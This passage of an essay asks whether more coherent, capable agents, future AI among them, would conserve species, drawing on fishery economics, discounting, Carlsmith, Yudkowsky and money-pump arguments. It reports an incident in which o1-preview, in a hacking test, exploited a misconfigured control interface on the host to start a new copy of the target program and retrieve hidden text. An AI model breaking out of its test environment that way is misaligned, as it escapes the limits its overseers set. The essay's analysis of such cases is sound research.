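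Catching the last animals is usually harder than catching the first. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, objects that some models of optimal extinction leave this out. When fish are scarcer, a ship finds fewer per day, so the cost of catching each one rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. Eventually that cost exceeds the price of the fish, and even an owner who cares only about money stops fishing.

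The table applies this to the first herd of whales, with K = 100,000, r = 5%, a price of $10,000 and no minimum viable population. A ship catches one whale a day when 20,000 are left, and proportionally fewer as the herd shrinks.

| Cost of a ship per day | Whales kept by an owner with d = 3% | Whales kept by an owner with d = 10% | Herd at which hunting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
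| $500 | 22,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| $5,000 | 34,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |

The owners stop well before the last column because a larger herd makes every later whale cheaper to catch. Olson and Roy (1996) prove, in a more general model, that if this effect is strong enough, conservation can pay even when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate at every stock size.

Sinn allows for two exceptions. Species that gather in dense schools or herds, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may remain easy to catch until almost none are left. And if the minimum viable population is larger than the herd size at which hunting becomes unprofitable, the hunters stop too late. In the bottom row, hunting stops at 10,000 animals, so a species that needed 12,000 to survive would die out.

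Economists still disagree about how often real owners would profit from extinction. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn reported in 2007 that in real fisheries the most profitable stock is larger than the stock that gives the highest sustainable catch, and that extinction is no threat even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the old fears about private ownership have some basis. Part of the dispute concerned how quickly catches fall as fish become scarce and how they respond to extra fishing effort. Clark showed that for some combinations of the two, extinction is not optimal at any discount rate, but for others it is optimal if prices and discount rates are high enough. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton and colleagues' estimates for one of their fisheries fell exactly on the boundary between these cases,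 where extinction is still possible.

This protection comes from cost, not restraint, as it did for sei whales before there were fast ships. In the table, making ships ten times cheaper reduces the impatient owner's herd from 16,000 to 1,900. A more capable agent would presumably have cheaper ships.

### A planner who keeps starting again

Clark's owner makes one plan and keeps to it. Many people discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, so their plans change as time passes. The fishing village, for example, preferred 150 tonnes in July until June arrived.

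Suppose a planner discounts the next ten years at 4% and everything later at 1%. If r is 5% and catching fish costs nothing, Clark's formula gives a stock of 0.1K at the first rate and 0.4K at the second. So the planner intends, roughly, to fish the stock down now and let it recover after ten years. But when those ten years are over, the planner applies the 4% rate to the next ten and postpones the recovery by another decade.

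Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou (2011), in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate*, show that such a plan may work if the planner sticks to it, but repeatedly restarting it can drive the stock so low that the best policy from there is to catch all the remaining fish. In a simpler three-period model, Hepburn, in *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse*, finds that a planner can cause a collapse without ever foreseeing one, because the planner always means to reduce the catch next time. This danger arises when the stock is close to its minimum viable population and its growth rate falls within a certain range.

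Both papers link their models to the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery in the 1970s. The models show how planners could have caused that collapse without wanting it, but can't establish that they did. Still, the models offer an unusually direct comparison between consistent and inconsistent agents. The planner could become consistent by keeping to the long-term plan, which would leave 0.4K in the rough example, or by applying 4% to every year, which would leave a steady 0.1K. Either would leave at least as many fish as putting off the recovery forever, because the temptation is always to catch more now.

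### Many sensible whalers

Most of the world's fish have never had a single owner. Under open access, anyone with a boat may fish. Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, summarize the standard result that fishing expands until the average boat only just covers its costs, and the stock ends up below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. An owner who sought the most profit from a steady catch would keep the stock above that level.

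In the whale example, open access produces the outcome in the last column of the table. Suppose ten equal fleets hunt the same herd, each with a discount rate of 3%. With ships at $5,000 a day, a fleet that owned the whole herd would keep 34,000 whales. But when ten fleets share it, a fleet that spares a whale can expect to catch only a tenth of its young, so its return in new whales falls from at most 5% a year to at most 0.5%. Each fleet does better to kill the whale and invest the money, and the herd shrinks to 10,000, where hunting is no longer profitable. Even fleets that value living whales may not stop, because they gain little by sparing a whale that another ship will kill next week.

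Each of the ten fleets is coherent, and making them more coherent would not help. They are like the council whose members each had a sensible ranking but whose combined votes formed a cycle.

Industrial whaling, the largest historical case, killed about 2.9 million whales between 1900 and 1999, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere, according to Scientific American. In the Southern Ocean, whalers began with the largest species and worked down to the smallest. They reduced Antarctic blue whales from about 256,000 to 395 and fin whales from about 325,000 to between 3,250 and 6,500, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal.

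The whaling nations had a commission that was supposed to limit the catch, but they spent years negotiating how to divide it, a process that FAO, the United Nations food agency, describes as long, complicated and frustrating. The commission did not adopt a policy of keeping the total catch of fin and sei whales below what the stocks could replace until 1966, shortly after its members agreed to stop hunting blue whales in the Southern Hemisphere. For the 1968–69 Antarctic season the limit was 3,200 blue-whale units, a measure that counted several smaller whales as one blue whale. Japan received 1,493 units, the Soviet Union 976 and Norway 731, according to Statistics Norway's *International Whaling Statistics LXIV*.

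Clark argued that blue whales breed so slowly that a single profit-seeking owner could have wiped them out too, so depletion alone doesn't show that disunity was to blame. The false catch records are better evidence that it was. Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014) estimate in *Emptying the oceans* that the Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales and failed to report 178,811 of them, a third of the total. A sole owner would have no reason to falsify its own records, since an accurate count helps it plan future hunts profitably, so the secrecy makes sense only if other whalers would have objected.

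How a consistent owner would treat a stock after such a hunt depends on how much of it is left. In *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979) calculate that an owner who takes over a heavily depleted fishery should close it completely until the stock recovers, if the idle boats can be sold for what they are worth. If the boats have no other use, the owner should let the stock recover less, because the money spent on the boats can't be recovered and fishing with them is cheap. Under Cropper's conditions, the owner would instead catch the remaining animals.

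### When fishers own a share

Some governments have tried to give a fishery's many users the incentives of a single owner. In a catch-share system, scientists set a limit on the total catch, and each fisher owns a percentage of it, which many systems let them sell. Without such shares, even a well-chosen limit leads to a race to fish, because any fish one boat leaves will count towards another's catch. Each share also becomes more valuable as the stock grows.

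*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable catch shares. The researchers counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below a tenth of its previous maximum. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but the rate was about half as high among those with catch shares. Those fisheries had been declining much like the others before they adopted the shares. When the researchers matched them with similar fisheries elsewhere, each further year of catch shares lowered the proportion in collapse by about half a percentage point, which roughly offset the yearly rise in collapse among the rest.

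Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, point out two weaknesses. Governments may introduce shares where a fishery is already doing well, or where it is in such trouble that everyone accepts reform, so the health of the stock may be a cause of the policy. And a small catch doesn't always mean there are few fish. Their own study covered about 800 species in more than 170 national fishing zones and allowed for differences between fisheries with and without shares. It found that shares made collapse about 7 to 8% less likely on average. The benefit took around a decade to appear, and it was greater where fishers could trade their shares, where owners' rights were very secure and where the fish grew quickly.

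Direct measurements of fish in the water give weaker support. Isaksen and Richter found no statistically significant effect in the few fisheries with such data, and they describe earlier studies with mixed results. One of these, by Essington, found that catch shares in North America made catches steadier from year to year but did not change average stocks, as reported in *New study finds catch shares improve consistency, not health, of fisheries* (2009). Catch shares may help overfished stocks but do little for healthy ones, which would explain a small average effect.

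Binding rules also seem to work. Since 1996, American law has required managers to cut the catch once a stock falls below a set threshold, and to rebuild the stock within ten years where biology allows. The European Union had comparable fisheries but no such requirement until 2013. Frank and Oremus found that American stocks under rebuilding plans grew by 52% relative to similar European ones. Depleted American stocks had kept declining before 1996 but increased afterward. Recoveries were stronger where fishers kept to the catch limits, which fishers in New England often exceeded.

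American officials already had the power to reduce catches before 1996, but the new law took away much of their freedom to delay. That restriction is the commitment that Duncan and colleagues' planner lacks. However, the officials may have delayed because of industry pressure, not because their own preferences kept changing. At least 69% of the rebuilt stocks were worth more in the long run than they would have been without the policy, even after allowing for the lost catches. For some or all of the others, an owner interested only in fishing revenue might have had no reason to rebuild.

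### What consistent agents would still destroy

If people became more consistent and nothing else changed, they would lose fewer species to lapses, postponed recoveries and badly handled uncertainty. Open access would be just as destructive, because choices that are sensible for each individual add up to a bad result. Ending open access requires an agreement, an enforceable rule or a single owner, and in every row of the table a single owner leaves at least as many whales as rival fleets would.

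The remaining losses would come from consistent maximizing, and would fall on species that breed more slowly than other investments grow, are cheap to catch and are worth much more dead than alive. Hunting would probably account for the smaller share of these losses. Fisher reports that most experts regard habitat loss as a greater danger, and Fraser and colleagues describe later models in which a species dies out because its owner regards it as a poor investment. A forest that brings in 2% of its sale value each year is worth less to a purely commercial owner than a soybean farm that brings in 6%, so an owner with consistent values could still clear it.

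Step 2 is strongest in cases like this. An owner who would profit from clearing the forest but never gets round to it protects it through inaction, and a more consistent owner would clear it. But the protection lasts only as long as the owner, the heirs and any later buyers all keep failing to act.

Disagreement between people can protect a forest for longer if each of them has a veto. If ten heirs must all sign to sell a forest, it may stand for generations even if nine of them want the money. If any heir could fell the trees and keep the proceeds, the same disagreement would probably lead one of them to clear it within a year.

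## Do people spare species because they can afford to?

An owner who never gets round to selling a forest may not need the money. People with plenty of resources can protect other species without giving up anything they badly want, and people who face little competition can do it without losing ground to rivals. If this explains their restraint, making people more consistent would not end it, but poverty or harsher competition could.

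A coherent agent can behave this way without its values changing. Suppose an agent controls R units of land and could set aside 50 of them as a reserve for a large predator. If each unit is worth one point to the agent, it always loses 50 points by creating the reserve. If the x units it keeps for its own use are worth 80 ln(x) points in total, each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the loss from creating the reserve shrinks as R grows.

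| Value of own use | Cost of the reserve at R = 100 | Cost at R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 50 |
| 80 ln(x) | 55 | 0.4 |

If the agent in the second row values the predator's survival at 1 point, it uses the land when it has 100 units and keeps the reserve when it has 10,000. If it places no value on the predator, it uses the land in both cases, because even with 10,000 units it still gains 0.4 points by doing so. A surplus reduces how much an agent loses by sparing a species, but doesn't make it want to spare one.

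### Income and conservation

If surplus matters, richer people should spend more on nature, and per person they do. Governments in Asia spent $93 billion on "nature-based solutions" in 2023, against $59 billion in North America and $34 billion in Europe, according to United Nations figures in Eco-Business' *Asia is the world's biggest spender on nature* (2026). That comes to about $20 a person in Asia, $45 in Europe and $100 or more in North America. But the richer regions didn't spend a larger share of their output. Asia and North America both spent roughly 0.2%, and Europe a little over 0.1%. Three regions are too few to establish much, especially when China accounts for most of the Asian total. The category also includes work that people do largely for their own benefit, such as restoring wetlands to prevent floods.

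The share of land a country protects follows income even less closely. Bhutan protects about half of its land and the United States about an eighth, though the average income in Bhutan is a small fraction of that in the United States. Bhutan's constitution also requires at least 60% of the country to remain forested permanently. But much of Bhutan is too steep to farm, so protecting that land costs little regardless of how wealthy the country is.

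Forests often shrink while a country is developing and grow back once it is rich. Woodland covered about 5% of Britain after the First World War and covers about 13% today, but much of the new woodland is conifer plantation, and Britain still imports most of its wood. A rich country can buy timber, beef and soybeans from abroad and let its own less fertile fields return to forest, while farmers elsewhere clear land to supply it. Comparing forest cover with income would then make the switch to imports look like restraint.

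Rich countries have also often destroyed their most troublesome wildlife already. British farmers don't have to tolerate wolves, while a Tanzanian farmer may lose a year's maize to elephants. Income also tends to rise with schooling, city life and effective government, any of which might affect conservation. To isolate the effect of surplus, researchers would have to follow the same people as they became richer and include the damage done in producing their imports.

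*An overview of global biodiversity finance* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the latest world estimate of conservation spending, covering public and private money, both domestic and international. Eco News' *Biodiversity finance reached USD 74.9-92.4 billion annually between 2023 and 2025* (2026) reports the total as between $74.9 billion and $92.4 billion a year over that period. That is about 0.07 to 0.08% of world output. The true share is probably higher, because the figure for the largest component, governments' domestic spending, covers only 104 countries with 61% of world output, as a Ukrainian summary by Литвинова, *ОЕСР* (2026), notes. If the other countries spend at the same rate, the total is about 0.1%.

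So people could afford far more conservation than they pay for, and they also pay for a great deal of damage. ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) gives a United Nations estimate that $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature in 2023, including $2.4 trillion in public subsidies for things such as fossil fuels, farming and water use. On the same broad measure, nature-based solutions received $220 billion from all sources, less than a tenth of the subsidies alone. Cutting a harmful subsidy would save a government money, so it wouldn't need a surplus to do it. Governments probably keep these subsidies because the people who receive them resist cuts, much as the people who stood to gain from the Tellico Dam kept that project alive. If a government pays to restore a river and also pays farmers to drain it, any inconsistency in its priorities harms the river's fish.

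More wealth does not reliably bring more money for nature either. The world economy grew between 2023 and 2025, but support for protected and conserved areas fell from over $1.2 billion to $1 billion, according to Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year, putting global conservation bargain under strain*. At a United Nations conference in October 2026, governments and other funders announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). That is about 0.002% of one year's world output.

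### Hanson's dream time

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the values people now indulge will last. In a 2009 essay he called the present a "dreamtime", an idea he revisits fifteen years later in *Dreamtime Drift*. Most of our ancestors lived close to subsistence, where a serious mistake could kill them, and Hanson expects our distant descendants to live closer to it again. People today are rich enough to "live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs". Their wealth also lets them hold what he calls non-adaptive values, roughly those that don't help their holders survive, multiply or spread their way of life.

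The dreamtime would end because some groups grow faster than others. People in rich countries have few children, but some groups there, such as the Hutterites, a Christian farming community, have many. If such groups keep their customs, they will eventually outnumber everyone else. Hanson's *Staying Like Foragers* argues that wealth, health and peace have made people unusually willing and able to act on moral preferences like those of ancient foraging bands.

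First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes Hanson's own examples of waste: medicine that doesn't improve health and education that doesn't make people more productive. Money spent on a deep-sea snail that hardly anyone will ever see also fits that description. But non-adaptive values need not be incoherent. A childless couple who leave everything to a marsh may have consistent preferences, even though fewer people will inherit their values than those of a couple with ten children. If Hanson is right, human conservation is weak evidence about a crowded and competitive future, because competition would remove the surplus. It would still be relevant to a single AI system without serious rivals, which wouldn't face that pressure.

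Competition removes a value faster when acting on it takes more resources. In his exchange with Soares, Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources an agent would use to help weaker beings get what they want. He argues that there is almost no selection against very small amounts of it.

Because growth compounds, it matters how much an agent gives up to help weaker beings. Suppose two agents reinvest everything and grow by 5% a year, except that one gives up a fixed share of its growth to help them. If it gives up 1%, its rival is 117 times as large after 10,000 years. If it gives up 0.1%, close to the share of output that the world spends on biodiversity, the rival is 1.6 times as large. If it gives up a millionth, the rival is only 0.05% larger. No economy could grow by 5% a year for that long, so the gap would be even smaller in practice.

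The calculation assumes that kindness takes a small and steady share of resources. A value that forbids the one move that would win a war could lose its holder everything at once, even if it had taken little until then. Christiano also accepts that developers would eventually train kindness out of an AI system if they trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. Weak selection against kindness can only preserve kindness that already exists, so it matters whether AI systems would have any to begin with, which is the subject of Christiano's wider case.

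### Can good values compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the general problem in a July 2025 talk, distinguishing two dangers that people often confuse (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). In one, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as when two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other. Everyone involved would welcome a way out, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better ways to make agreements will help. The rival whaling fleets had this kind of problem.

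The other danger is that good values are themselves a handicap. Under Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", they are not, because an agent with good values can gather resources in exactly the same way as its rivals and differ only in what it finally does with them. Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up an entire galaxy would let a spacefaring agent reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even for making paperclips, would refuse. A locust-like agent would burn it, and nobody could talk it into a truce, because burning the galaxy wouldn't deprive it of anything it wants.

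Conservation is especially hard to combine with strategy-stealing. Someone who wants paperclips can wait to make them until after conquering, but blue whales can't be brought back if the oceans are stripped in order to win. Carlsmith lists a similar weakness for values that require an agent to protect frail biological humans. Refusing to lie or steal could be another handicap.

Carlsmith also suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, an agent might win by using a strategy that causes great suffering, which it would have rejected if it had thought about it. This complicates step 3, the claim that more capable agents become more coherent. If agents sometimes win because they don't examine their values, the most successful agent may not be the most coherent.

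Carlsmith's proposed remedy is to limit competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by capping military power. The Endangered Species Act and the bans on whaling do something similar on a small scale, so that firms willing to spare animals don't lose business to firms that aren't. Carlsmith fears that broader controls could produce tyranny or stagnation, but he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of them. He is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be. Its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and might be conscious. He compares such a future with nature today, about which people already have mixed feelings. Ruthless competition produced the whales and forests that people now want to protect.

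### A billionaire and $77

Suppose competition is no threat, and one AI system has the whole output of the Sun. Sparing Earth's sunlight would mean giving up as small a share of that output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's fortune. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to". Whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants it, and very little on his fortune, since a much poorer person who wanted the cookie could buy it too.

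An agent that wanted to keep people alive could do so with far less than all of Earth's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though it leaves out the energy lost in growing food. Forests and whales would need much more, so an agent that cared only about people might not preserve them.

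Some people hope that humans could trade for their sunlight instead, citing comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes both parties continue to exist. It doesn't show that what a weaker party produces is worth more than the land or light it uses. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but many owners sent them to the glue factory because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. The whale owner in the earlier example made the same kind of calculation.

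Even a slight wish to spare other species might come too late, as it did for the predator whose habitat the growing agent cleared while it still had few resources. An agent that already collects nearly all of the Sun's light would give up little by leaving Earth alone. But an AI system that still depended on Earth for its land, metals and energy would give up a large part of everything within reach.

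Yudkowsky also warns against reading too much into the restraint of people who have never had much power. An easygoing friend may seem to have no wish to change the world, but that friend has never had the option of changing it by pressing a button.

### Would firms build easygoing AI?

An AI system might also leave resources alone because it is undemanding. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds a system that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers no one. OpenAI would consider this a failure and build another. Hard problems such as curing cancer take persistence, so an easygoing system would be less profitable than a driven one. If OpenAI decided to stop there, Meta or another company would continue building AI systems. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy system might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort.

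Yudkowsky's evidence is an incident with o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a test of hacking skills, the model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that this tenacity was a by-product of training the model to notice its errors, back up and try another way, which also made it good at difficult questions.

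The incident is good evidence that training for results produces persistence, but the task had a definite end, and the model had no further use for the machine once it had the text. Persistence doesn't by itself make a goal open-ended or remove concern for others. A conservation biologist can be as tenacious as a mining engineer. Commercial pressure would remove restraint that came from laziness, which is a form of slack, but its effect on a conservation value would depend on the customer. A hospital that wants a new drug loses nothing if the system that designs it also cares about forests. A logging company might well lose money, and would have a reason to buy from a firm whose system raised no objection.

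## Do money-pump arguments show that capable agents become coherent?

A system can pursue every task very persistently and still have circular preferences. According to step 3, greater capability would remove these and other kinds of incoherence. People usually support this claim by imagining a dealer who profits from circular preferences.

Suppose an agent starts with a forest and 100 units of money, and a dealer owns a farm and a toll road. The agent prefers the forest to the farm, the farm to the road and the road to the forest, and it will pay 1 unit each time to swap its plot for one it prefers.

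| Trade | Agent's plot | Agent's money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Forest | 100 |
| Pays 1 to swap the forest for the road | Road | 99 |
| Pays 1 to swap the road for the farm | Farm | 98 |
| Pays 1 to swap the farm for the forest | Forest | 97 |

After one cycle the agent has the same forest and 3 fewer units, although it approved of every swap. After 33 cycles it has 1 unit left.

A money pump works only if the agent can undo its trades. Here it can, because only deeds change hands and the forest is left standing. If the agent instead had a single plot and paid to convert it, it would clear the forest for a road, replace the road with a farm and stop, because nobody can restore an old forest for 1 unit. The agent would lose the forest without making the repeated payments from which it could learn that something was wrong with its preferences.

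### From a dealer to a utility function

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2007 that self-improving systems would remove weaknesses of this kind, and Yudkowsky later developed the argument. In outline it runs:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility risks making dominated choices, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't make dominated choices.
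3. Sufficiently capable agents therefore maximize expected utility.

The first premise covers much more than cycles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four requirements: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence means, roughly, that a preference between two options stays the same when each is combined with the same chance of a third outcome. Their theorem isn't about losses, so a defender of the premise has to show separately that breaking any of the four requirements exposes an agent to loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to show this for each requirement.

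The simple cycle in the table fails against an agent that knows which offers are coming. Suppose the dealer leaves as soon as the agent refuses an offer. The agent can work out that if it ever held the farm, it would pay to get the forest back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with the forest and 97 units, while refusing would leave it with the road and 99. It prefers the road, so it pays 1 unit for the road and refuses the second offer, having lost nothing by its own standards.

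Gustafsson has a version that works even if the agent foresees the later offers. The agent again starts with the forest, but now the dealer leaves as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The dealer first offers to leave for 1 unit, then to swap the forest for the farm for free, and finally to swap the forest for the road, also for free. The agent knows that it would accept the third offer, since it prefers the road to the forest. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with the road, and it prefers the farm to the road, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first would then leave it with the farm. It prefers the forest to the farm by more than 1 unit, so it pays the dealer to leave, although it could have kept the forest for free by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, the agent would pay over $1 million by the same reasoning.

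Such an agent might decide in advance to refuse every offer and stick to that decision. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer it would be turning down a road it prefers, for the sake of a plan that no longer serves it. The agent might instead treat "the forest minus 1 unit, when I could have kept everything" as a separate and worse outcome. The same move earlier let the landowner with circular preferences pass as coherent. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and argues that it is irrational to care about having been pumped for its own sake.

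These replies concern what is rational, whereas step 3 is a prediction. A developer could build a system that sticks to its plans, and it would keep its money even if philosophers considered it irrational. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational if they lead to a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and not that they usually have bad effects.

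### Which requirement each pump supports

Money pumps for the other requirements are harder to construct. Take independence, which a warden might violate when choosing between two ways to protect ducklings from foxes. The safe method saves 100 for certain, while the bold method has a half chance of saving 300 and otherwise saves none. Considering only the foxes, the warden prefers the safe method. But there is also a one-in-three chance that a storm will kill all the ducklings first. With the storm included, the safe method has a two-thirds chance of saving 100, the bold method has a one-third chance of saving 300, and the warden prefers the bold method.

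Suppose the warden has signed up for the bold method, and a contractor promises a free switch to the safe one if no storm comes. The warden knows they would accept, which would turn the bold plan into the safe one. They currently like the safe plan less, so they pay the contractor a small sum to withdraw the offer. They could have kept the bold method without paying by refusing the switch when it came. Many people choose in much the same way in a set of gambles called the Allais paradox.

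The table lists the requirements and the arguments that Gustafsson gives for them.

| Requirement | An agent that breaks it | How the agent loses | Does the argument assume completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Prefers forest to farm, farm to road and road to forest | Pays the dealer to leave | No |
| Completeness | Has no preference between a forest and $1 million, or between the same forest and $990,000 | Gives up land it could have kept | No, this is the point at issue |
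| Transitivity | Prefers forest to farm and farm to road, but is indifferent between forest and road | Making the forest slightly worse breaks the indifference and completes a cycle | Yes |
| Independence | Switches methods like the warden | Pays to prevent its own later choice | Only in the stronger form that expected utility theory needs |
| Continuity | Refuses to accept any risk to a bird for money, however small | Pays a fixed sum to remove a tiny risk, which is not quite a money pump | Yes |

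The ban on cycles is weaker than transitivity. An agent that prefers forest to farm and farm to road, but has a gap between forest and road, has no cycle, so the dealer's ordinary pump doesn't work on it. Its preferences still violate transitivity and fit no utility function. The argument therefore relies heavily on completeness to get from "no cycles" to "maximizes expected utility".

### A forest or $1 million

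An agent owns 100 hectares of forest. It has no preference between the forest and $1 million, and would still have none if the forest were a hectare or two smaller or the sum were $10,000 lower. It does prefer 100 hectares to 99, and $1 million to $990,000.

A dealer offers $1 million for the forest. The agent has no preference between the forest and the money, so it might accept. The dealer then offers to sell back 99 hectares for the same $1 million, and again the agent might accept. The agent now has 99 hectares instead of 100, and the dealer has gained a hectare for nothing. If the agent kept choosing this way, the forest would shrink until the agent preferred the money. A landowner with this kind of gap in preference may hesitate to sell, but will also find it harder to object to each small loss.

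But the agent doesn't have to accept either offer. It might take the $1 million and refuse to buy anything back, in which case the dealer has bought a forest without exploiting the agent. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anyone and constructs a pump with four offers. As before, the dealer leaves once the agent accepts an offer.

| Offer | What the agent would have if it accepted |
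|---|---|
| First | 99 hectares |
| Second | 98 hectares |
| Third | $1 million |
| Fourth | $990,000 |

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps its 100 hectares. At the fourth offer, it has no preference between the forest and $990,000, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer, of $1 million, therefore risks leaving it with $990,000 and can't lead to anything it prefers to $1 million. So it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between 98 hectares and $1 million, and again it might choose either. Refusing the first offer, of 99 hectares, therefore risks leaving it with 98 and can't lead to anything it prefers to 99. So the agent accepts the first offer, giving up a hectare as a precaution.

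The precaution makes sense only if the agent can't rely on its later choices. In this argument, the agent's later self considers only the options still open and ignores those it has already turned down.

### Thornley's rule

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that a capable agent has no reason to ignore the options it has turned down. It could follow a rule of never choosing anything it likes less than one of them.

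In the pump with two offers, an agent that has sold 100 hectares for $1 million will not buy back 99, because it turned down 100. In the pump with four offers, an agent that refuses $1 million will not later accept $990,000, and one that refuses 99 hectares will not later accept 98. The agent can therefore safely refuse the first offer. It may end up with the whole forest or with $1 million, but never with a smaller forest or a smaller sum.

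The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference if the agent's preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the rule forbids one of the last two options because it is worse than something the agent turned down earlier. The agent would have to act against a preference only if it liked the other option even less. But then both options would be worse than the earlier one, and an agent with foresight would not have turned that one down.

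Gustafsson had considered a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He agrees that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but argues that it doesn't. An agent that planned to keep its forest and now faces the fourth offer has no preference between the forest and $990,000. It planned to refuse $990,000 only because $1 million was available. That option is now gone, so choosing $990,000 would not be a mistake.

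The objection may be right about rationality, but that wouldn't help step 3. An agent can follow the rule without regarding violations as irrational. Since the rule has no downside and prevents losses, training or deliberate design could produce an agent that follows it about as easily as one with complete preferences. The agent would need to remember which offers it had turned down, though. Two agents holding $1 million could respond differently to an offer of 99 hectares because only one of them had turned down 100.

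The clearest example of slack protecting a habitat involved a gap. The landowner couldn't compare the whole marsh with the half-drained one, and so left it whole. That owner can follow Thornley's rule by keeping what they have unless someone offers something they prefer, and will then keep all 100 hectares when faced with the dealer's four offers. The money-pump argument is therefore weakest against gaps, the kind of incoherence that best fits step 2.

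The rule doesn't generally protect the forest. An agent that follows it can sell all 100 hectares on a whim, as long as it gets the full $1 million. The owner's habit of leaving things alone has drawbacks too. If the dealer would buy the forest for $1 million and then sell a better one for the same price, an owner who heard about the second offer too late would miss the better forest. But an owner with complete preferences who valued the original forest at $1.05 million would also miss it.

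Other pressures may still end a deadlock. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to be there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle the argument. They have a strong reason to settle it, since sitting in the car gives them neither the mountain nor the sea. The landowner loses less by hesitating, because leaving the marsh alone is one of the two options.

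### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the gap is enough for a money pump. If the agent has no preference either way, he would swap the two goods in whichever direction completed his cycle, and the agent would not object. He combined this with the complete class theorem, which says that a policy (a plan for what to do after each possible observation) avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. He concluded that at least one theorem of the kind Thornley denied does exist.

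Thornley answered that the complete class theorem starts from complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that agents must have them. The swaps don't show it either, because an agent that follows the rule does object to some of them. He added that Yudkowsky's pump against circular preferences rules out only cycles, not every failure of transitivity.

Yudkowsky then compared the reply to pointing out that a rock escapes the theorem because it has no preferences to exploit, which he said reveals nothing about powerful agents. He asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future effectively and avoids dominated choices but doesn't behave like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He offered instead an agent that can be as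 powerful as we like. It prefers one option to a slightly worse version of it, but it has neither a preference nor indifference between either of these and a third option.

Thornley's example meets the logical challenge. An agent could be extremely good at growing forests and making money and still have no ranking of 100 hectares of forest against $1 million. The example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an agent, and Thornley accepts that future AI systems might maximize expected utility for other reasons. He is interested in these gaps partly because he hopes developers will create them on purpose, to make AI agents that let people shut them down.

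### Would following the rule fill in the gaps?

Thornley's rule could make an agent more coherent in practice. After turning down 100 hectares for $1 million, the agent refuses to buy 99 hectares for $1 million, as if it preferred the money. If each choice settles another comparison, the agent might eventually behave like one with complete preferences, a process researchers call trammelling.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) studies a more precise rule for agents with incomplete preferences. At each point, the agent discards any available plan that is worse than another available plan. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule can't be forced into a sure loss and won't end up with one by picking arbitrarily. The result also holds when outcomes are uncertain, and it allows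 some failures of transitivity, as long as the agent has no cycle containing a strict preference.

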